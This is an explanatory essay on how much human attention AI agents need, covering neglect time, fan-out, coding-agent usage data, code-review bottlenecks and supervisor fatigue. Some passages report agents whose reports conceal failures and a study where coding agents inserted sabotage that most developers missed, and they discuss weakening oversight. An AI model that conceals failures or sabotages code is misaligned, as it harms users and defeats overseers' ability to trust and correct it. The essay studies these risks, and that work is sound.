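| Setting | Neglect tolerance | Interaction time | Attention demand | Fan-out | What complicates the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel booking | Low | High | High | High | Each booking limits the others |
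| Evaluating candidates for a job | Low | High | High | Low | Experts disagree, use different scales and give criteria different weights |
| Human-robot teaming | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | People and robots usually interact a lot |
| Personal finance | Medium | Medium | High | Low | There are many options, legal rules and long-term consequences |
| Scheduling meetings | High | Medium | Medium | Low | People have conflicting constraints, and the agent has limited access to their information |
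| Planning medical treatment | High | Low | Low | Low | Specialists, nurses, insurance and operating rooms all have to be coordinated |

Talamadupula and colleagues give few reasons for individual ratings. Their clearest explanation is for human-robot teaming, where interaction time is high because the work requires extensive interaction. The difficulties they describe in the other settings make some ratings plausible but don't fully explain them. For example, hiring and medical treatment both involve several experts, yet they have opposite ratings for the first three measures.

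The ratings describe a typical case, and Talamadupula and colleagues warn that particular cases may differ. For example, a meeting between peers can be harder to arrange than one called by the head of the organisation, because people tend to be flexible about their other commitments when the head invites them.

They also rate each setting on four other measures. Compliance is how well an agent's actions convey that it intends to comply. It is low for human-robot teaming and high everywhere else. The other three come from a 2007 study by Keller and colleagues of how hard it is to configure computer systems:

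- Execution complexity is the number of actions and switches between contexts. It is high for travel and personal finance.
- Parameter complexity is how many parameters the actions use and how much their use varies. It is low for human-robot teaming, medium for travel and high for the rest.
- Memory complexity is how many values a person has to remember along the way. Its ratings are the same as for parameter complexity.

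A planner could count most of these from a plan before anyone carries it out. It can't work out neglect and interaction times this way, because they also depend on how well the agent works and how quickly the person understands it.

### Do the ratings fit the formulas?

Under the original formula, attention demand depends only on the ratio of interaction time to neglect time, so it should fall or stay the same from each row of the table to the next. The only exception is that personal finance has a higher attention demand than human-robot teaming. Both have medium neglect tolerance, but personal finance has the lower interaction time, so its attention demand should be lower too.

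Coarse categories could explain this. Suppose a robot needs 20 minutes of attention and then works alone for 60, while a tax assistant needs 10 minutes and works alone for 15. If both 15 and 60 minutes count as medium, the ratings for the two times match the table, yet attention demand is 25% for the robot and 40% for the tax assistant. The robot's demand is lower only because its neglect time is four times as long as the assistant's, while its interaction time is twice as long. Talamadupula and colleagues don't give the cutoffs between categories, so readers can't check whether the real times differ in this way.

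The new definitions could also explain this. Someone filing a tax return may spend much longer thinking about the choices than communicating with the assistant. If attention demand includes that thinking and interaction time doesn't, the old formula no longer applies, and personal finance can have medium interaction time but high attention demand.

The fan-out ratings are harder to reconcile with the term's original meaning. Since FO = 1 / RAD, the setting with the lowest attention demand should have the highest fan-out. Medical treatment has the lowest attention demand, but its fan-out is low. Travel booking is the only setting with a high fan-out, although no setting has a higher attention demand. This comparison ranks the settings within each column, as Talamadupula and colleagues ask readers of their table to do, so "high" doesn't have to mean the same thing for different measures.

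The change from capacity to load can explain a reversal like this, but coarse categories can't. A traveller may have to deal with separate systems for flights, hotels and cars, which makes the load high, while a meeting may involve many people but only one scheduling agent. Medical treatment involves many specialists and nurses, but its low rating would also make sense if only software agents were counted.

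### When people want an agent to check in more often

Talamadupula and colleagues share the usual view in robotics that high neglect tolerance is good in human-robot teaming, because it shows that the agent is more independent. But they add that medical professionals may want a less independent agent, with lower neglect tolerance. People who use a scheduling agent, however, may not need to see every step of its work.

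Their table nevertheless rates medical treatment high for neglect tolerance. This is consistent if the table describes what is typical, since a typical level need not be the best one, and they say that the ratings don't represent "any intrinsic goodness". But they also offer the rule of thumb that a team is more likely to succeed if the planner's plans reflect the profile of the setting. That makes the profile a target, and a planner that followed it would leave doctors out for long periods, which the doctors may not want.

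Neglect time originally meant how long a system can be left alone before it goes wrong, so a medical agent with a shorter neglect time would not benefit anyone. Doctors may want an agent that could work alone for a long time but still asks for confirmation along the way.

Suppose an agent that arranges a planned birth can work for 4 hours before it needs 10 minutes of correction. Its attention demand is 10/250, or 4%. If the doctors instead check its work for 3 minutes after every 30 minutes, they spend 3/33, or 9%, of their time on it. But a mistake that they can spot then goes unseen for at most half an hour. That could easily be worth the extra attention because, as Talamadupula and colleagues note, some medical mistakes rule out later remedies.

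A researcher could represent this preference by raising the effectiveness threshold so that unconfirmed work stops being acceptable after 30 minutes. The neglect time would then be 30 minutes, even though the agent's abilities hadn't changed. The researcher should also report the 4 hours. Otherwise, a designer might try to fix an agent that already works well.

### How to measure these workflows

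A researcher could study travel booking by adapting the method that Crandall and colleagues used for robots in mazes. The threshold for acceptable performance might be an itinerary that stays within budget and has no impossible connections. Software would score the itinerary after each period in which the traveller could not answer the agent. The researcher would have to repeat this with leisure, business and international trips to get a typical figure.

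Some workflows also involve long waits for other people. Suppose a scheduling agent sends out invitations, waits a day for replies and then needs 2 minutes of the organiser's attention. If the whole day counts as neglect time, attention demand is about 0.1%, and one organiser could run more than 700 such agents. In practice, the organiser would lose track of the meetings with far fewer agents. The long wait may partly explain the high neglect tolerance in the table, but it mostly reflects how slowly people answer messages.

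A scheduling agent can also save one person's time by using other people's. Say an organiser needs 8 minutes to arrange a meeting by hand, and five colleagues spend a minute each on replies. With an agent, the organiser spends 1 minute, but each colleague spends 2 minutes answering its questions. The organiser's time falls by 88%, while the group's total falls only from 13 minutes to 11. Talamadupula and colleagues want such an agent to ask as few people as possible to reconsider their constraints, which would limit the extra time colleagues spend. A study of hiring would also have to add up the time of everyone on the panel.

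The original measures were made for human-robot teaming, one of the six settings, and researchers have measured its demands both before and after 2017. Their figures for attention demand range from about 10% for Xu and colleagues' inspection drones to 75% for the delivery robots that Amine and colleagues tested with a keyboard and mouse.

A single "medium" rating can't cover such a wide range. The interface alone made a large difference in Amine and colleagues' experiment, and it could matter just as much in travel or finance. So the 2017 ratings are best read as guesses about the agents and interfaces of the time. We can't tell from the robot studies whether the ratings for hiring or personal finance were right, because those decisions are so different.

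### Choosing plans that are easier to explain

A planner can't use ratings for whole settings to predict which of two trips to Seattle will be less work for the traveller, because both trips get the same ratings. Talamadupula and colleagues meant their table as a starting point. They hoped researchers would first use such measures to assess existing planners' plans, and later build planners that use the measures while searching for a plan.

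Later work partly does this by counting how much explanation a plan needs. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati consider a search robot whose commander has a map from before a disaster. Rubble has blocked some paths and others have opened up, so the robot's best route may look wrong to the commander. The robot can take a route that makes sense on the old map, if that route is still passable, or take the best route and explain the relevant changes. It doesn't report every change, because that could overload a commander who is running the whole operation.

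The planner chooses the plan and explanation with the lowest value of:

Length of explanation + α × extra cost of the plan

The extra cost is how much more the plan costs than the robot's lowest-cost plan, and α sets its weight relative to the length of the explanation. Suppose the best route costs 10 and requires the robot to explain three changes to the map, while a more familiar route costs 12 and needs no explanation. With α = 1, the best route totals 3 and the familiar route totals 2, so the robot takes the familiar route. With α = 2, the familiar route's total rises to 4, so the robot takes the best route and explains the changes.

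This calculation can distinguish between two plans for the same job, unlike a rating for a whole setting. But it counts changes in the person's beliefs, not minutes of attention. A commander may take in three blocked doors at a glance and then spend several minutes on one change that affects the whole rescue.

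## How much human attention do today's AI agents need?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to do a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. In early 2026, a typical run of one popular coding agent lasted less than a minute, though a few lasted most of an hour. Developers who run several agents at once often run about three. Much of the attention agents need comes after they stop, when somebody has to check their work.

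### What the measures mean for software

The robot measures apply to agents fairly directly. Neglect time ends when the agent stops, asks a question or goes wrong. Interaction time covers instructing the agent, answering its questions, approving its actions and reviewing its work. Unanswered questions and finished results that nobody has looked at both add to wait time.

The main difficulty is telling when neglect time has ended. The toy robot stands still when it reaches a tree, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on and deliver something that looks finished. Suppose an agent opens the wrong version of a file 5 minutes into a 40-minute run. Its neglect time is only 5 minutes, and the supervisor has to examine and probably throw away the work it did in the other 35.

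Watching the agent can catch such a mistake early. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents regularly, and one described stopping a run because the agent was "looking at the wrong folder". Ten of the 12 often watched their agents and gave up free time to do so. Asking the agent how the run went is not a safe substitute. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research showing that agents' reports can conceal failures.

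### Why review matters so much

Suppose an agent needs 2 minutes of instruction, works for 40 minutes and then needs 8 minutes of review. It takes 10 minutes of attention in every 50, so one supervisor can run five such agents. If review takes twice as long, the supervisor can run only three.

| Case | Run (minutes) | Instruction (minutes) | Review (minutes) | Fan-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
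| Original agent | 40 | 2 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Review takes twice as long | 40 | 2 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Agent runs twice as long, same review | 80 | 2 | 8 | 9.0 |
| Agent runs twice as long, twice as much to review | 80 | 2 | 16 | 5.4 |
| Agent does the same work in half the time | 20 | 2 | 8 | 3.0 |

A longer run raises fan-out a lot only if review time doesn't grow with it. An agent that works twice as long will often produce twice as much code to review, so the supervisor can run barely more agents than before.

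The last row shows that a better agent can lower fan-out. Because this agent finishes sooner, the supervisor can keep only three busy. But each result still takes 10 minutes of attention, so the supervisor handles six results an hour either way. For agents that finish their tasks, attention per acceptable result is therefore more informative than the number of agents. If the supervisor rejects one result in four, attention per acceptable result rises from 10 minutes to about 13, while fan-out stays at five.

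### How long agents run

The largest set of usage figures comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. It measures turns, which start when the agent begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A turn is closer to activity time than to neglect time, because the supervisor may be watching throughout.

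The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and over several months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The longest turns changed much more, and so did people's habits as they gained experience:

| Measure | Earlier, or with less experience | Later, or with more experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn length that only 1 turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
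| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

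The earlier increase was gradual, even when new models came out. If the length of the runs had depended only on the models' abilities, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all contributed. Trust matters here, as it does with robots, because supervisors may underestimate how long a machine can manage on its own.

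Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more. A user who approves each action individually can refuse a bad one before it happens and so has little reason to interrupt, whereas a user who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring, though it adds that they may also be attempting harder tasks.

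The agent often ends the run itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons for its stops:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
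- to ask for missing passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude sorted the sessions into these categories. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

Counting stops is a poor way to measure interaction time, because entering a password takes seconds and choosing between two designs may take half an hour. Stops can also be useful. An agent that asks a question after 5 minutes has a shorter run than one that guesses and continues for 40, but if the guess is wrong, asking would have saved the supervisor a lot of review.

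Newer figures are counts of turns, actions and decisions instead of minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction led to around 10 actions on average. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

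Agents did much more per instruction when the supervisor seemed to know the task well. Each instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. The pattern held within each kind of work, although Claude judged expertise from the same transcripts used for these counts.

On average, the agent wrote 2,400 words per turn. Reading all of that would take 10 minutes at 238 words a minute, the average reading speed cited in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026). This is far longer than the median turn, so a supervisor who read everything would have no time left for a second agent. *ParallelPilot* also cites research in which developers often skimmed or ignored long records of an agent's actions.

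Neither of Anthropic's reports gives the time people spent instructing or reviewing, so we can't calculate attention demand or fan-out from them. The June report also leaves out runs that start without a person in the session, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of use.

### Why a time horizon is not a neglect time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task the model completes with a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task would take a person, so the time horizon is not the same as neglect time, though the two are easy to confuse. METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. At around the same time, according to Anthropic, only one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

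Horizon and run time measure different things. If a model takes 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours, its horizon might be five hours and its run time 20 minutes. If the next model were twice as fast and could do tasks twice as long, the horizon would double but the run time would stay the same.

If an agent succeeds at five-hour tasks half the time, a supervisor who can't tell which attempts failed has to check them all. A supervisor who needs 90% of the results to be right would have to give the agent shorter tasks. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real-world consequences, whereas in ordinary use the agent asks questions and people interrupt it.

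Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Its staff intervened less over the same months that their success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, which supports this claim. Comparing five hours with 42 minutes adds little support, because Anthropic says the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Runs that are too short to use

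Supervisors can't always use the time they have while an agent is working. Pu and colleagues call many agent runs "micro-waits" because they are too long to watch and too short for other serious work. The people they interviewed also couldn't predict how long a run would take. One said it could take "five seconds, or like an hour".

Eleven of the 12 people switched to another work task while they waited, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media. Some found it hard to get back to work afterwards. When people stayed to watch, they felt they were wasting time and often couldn't follow what the agent was doing. One reported missing the end of a run despite watching for it.

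Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's. It shows decisions the agent has made without asking and suggests directions to explore, but it can't change the work itself. Sixteen people used agents with and without Sidecar to build a web application or make a video. With it, they spent less time away from the task, felt less distracted and noticed decisions they had forgotten to specify.

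People using Sidecar also reported a higher mental workload. Some of the extra effort was useful thinking about the task, and some went into working out how Sidecar's suggestions related to the main conversation. Under the usual formula, time spent with Sidecar counts as extra interaction, so it raises the agent's attention demand. That time could still be worthwhile if it prevents mistakes that would take longer to find later.

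### Which question to answer first

With several agents, questions can arrive faster than the supervisor can answer them. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) give the example of two coding agents that stop at the same time, one to ask which time zone defines a business day in a sales report and the other to ask whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

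An agent may be able to find the answer itself, for instance in old records. In Wang and colleagues' model, *p* is the probability that the answer is in the records at all, and *α* is the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

*pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. At some point, another search is no longer worth the delay and the agent should ask.

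An agent with other work to do may be better off asking earlier, because the supervisor can answer while the agent works. This removes some of the agent's waiting time even if the supervisor responds no faster. The agent can also keep looking for the answer after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds one.

Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that assesses each task separately is always best, because which question should be answered first depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other by sharing the supervisor. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced the total penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the system has the correct probabilities, so the reduction could be smaller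 in a real office.

### Running several agents at once

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually had three sessions open. The most sessions each participant had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who used a cloud service to spread small, separate problems over 20.

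All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. One said that after a while "it'd be over your brain, fried quickly". They missed questions from agents, forgot what they had asked each one to do, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting a long time. Unnoticed problems like these caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

Agents that edit the same files also behave like coordinated robots, because one agent's progress creates work for another. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence. Eleven of the 14 developers therefore divided the work so that agents would not edit each other's files.

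Long and colleagues designed ParallelPilot to help with this. It plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a record of each session, and shows on one screen which agents need attention. In a controlled experiment, 16 developers from the company each worked on two small projects, one using ParallelPilot and the other using the kind of tools they normally use. They had 20 minutes for the six tasks in each project.

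| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most agents running at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of six (average) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| People who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Agents they felt they could comfortably supervise in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Tasks per minute rose by 63%, while the peak number of agents rose by 41%, so running more agents probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The planning and the reminders may also have saved time. Some task saturation may have occurred too, since nearly everyone with ParallelPilot ran out of tasks.

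People did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents. The experiment also left out code review and merging, the parts of the job that take longer as agents produce more. The experiment is good evidence that a better display raises the number of agents people can keep running, but not that they could properly check the output of four agents all day.

How much attention an agent needs also depends on the size of its task. The 17 developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents small tasks, so watching the agent live was optional, and checking the result afterwards was easier than it would be after a long, complex run.

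### What happened to review when output doubled

The best evidence about review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that somebody normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

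Ten months later, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with coworkers in the same months, and attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. AI may also have caused the rest of the increase, but they could not separate its effect from other changes across the company.

Reviewing did not keep up:

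| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests that humans reviewed with written comments fell to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number of these reviews still grew to about 1.7 times its earlier level, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. The number of pull requests without such a review roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approving about twice as many without comment.

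So the company coped mainly by spending less human attention on each change, not by making careful review faster. It is unclear whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught problems that people used to catch.

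Human review is also less common among people who run fleets of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but the rate for fleet operators fell below 30%. The same operators' rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can't account for the whole gap.

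A software vendor's figures are consistent with this. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), Faros AI found in 2025 that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. In the earlier example, nearly doubling the review time cut the number of agents from five to about three. But the vendor's "review time" may include hours when a pull request was waiting in a queue, so people may not have spent 91% more time actively reviewing.

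Turning code into a delivered product takes other human work besides careful checking. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%, adding interactive agents brought the rise to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan's summary, developers using AI started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases.

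Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At that value, AI is a poor replacement for human effort, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. A standard economic formula shows what this implies. If *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort and both count equally, then:

Output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

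Starting from *A* = *H* = 1, raising AI effort to 2.8 increases output by 24%. If human effort stayed the same, even unlimited AI effort would increase output by only 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but the example shows how a large rise in coding can lead to a small rise in finished software. Supervision is only part of the missing human effort, since people also have to decide what to build and when to release it.

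### Mental fatigue

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultancy's survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies about mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI. Of those who used AI, 14% had experienced this fatigue, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

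Some uses of AI need more oversight, such as reading and interpreting its text, and others need less, such as leaving an agent to do administrative tasks. According to Fortune (2026), workers whose use needed more oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose use needed less.

These are self-reports from a single survey, so they can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, and people with demanding jobs may oversee more AI. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that time is only part of workload.

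### Will people be able to run more agents?

There are good reasons to expect agents to need less human attention. They already need fewer interventions on some work, and tools such as ParallelPilot make it easier to see which agents need help. AI can also help with code review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. But this also adds work, as 89% checked whether the AI's comments were valid.

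Some developers want to go further and look only at what fails. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a personal account by the practitioner Osmani, calls this "management by exception". A coordinating program hands out tasks from a list, and a person steps in only when something goes wrong. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, similarly proposes treating oversight as allocating attention instead of issuing commands.

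Management by exception could greatly raise fan-out. In the example with 40-minute runs, suppose that 10 results in every 100 are wrong and that automatic tests flag eight of them. If the supervisor reviews only those eight, review takes 64 minutes per 100 runs instead of 800. With the 2 minutes of instruction for each run included, fan-out rises from 5 to about 16. But two wrong results in every 100 now go through unreviewed, which may be acceptable for a private prototype but not for a payment system.

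Mitchell and colleagues argue that this direction is dangerous for a deeper reason, because supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Checking only the output misses some errors, so supervisors have to understand what the agent is doing while it works. But the agent produces more than they can follow, and after repeated requests for approval they learn to click without reading. They also get less practice at the work itself. When the agent fails, they know less about the situation and have less skill to deal with it.

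This is a modern version of what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for situations it can't handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a similar decline "oversight saturation" and warns that it may set in unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails.

One study that Long and colleagues cite suggests that review can already be very weak. More than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage into the code, and 94% failed to notice it. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted malicious code. The study doesn't show that using agents had made the developers worse at finding sabotage. Some of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting damage comes from other kinds of automation and from people writing essays with chatbots, so the effect on agent supervisors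 could be larger or smaller.

Anthropic's data partly support both sides. Experienced users interrupt more, which suggests they are still paying attention. But experts also get more work out of each instruction, and their sessions succeed more often, so an agent's value depends on what its supervisor has learned. If people now learn less because agents do the work, fan-out could rise for several years even as review gets worse.

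Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help supervisors keep track, and want employers to rotate supervisors and give them practice at the underlying work. These measures take time. If the supervisor in the example spent an extra 5 minutes per run working through part of the change by hand, the fan-out would fall from 5 to 3.7. An employer who looks only at the number of agents per person would count that as a loss, even if the other 8 minutes of review would not be worth doing without this practice.
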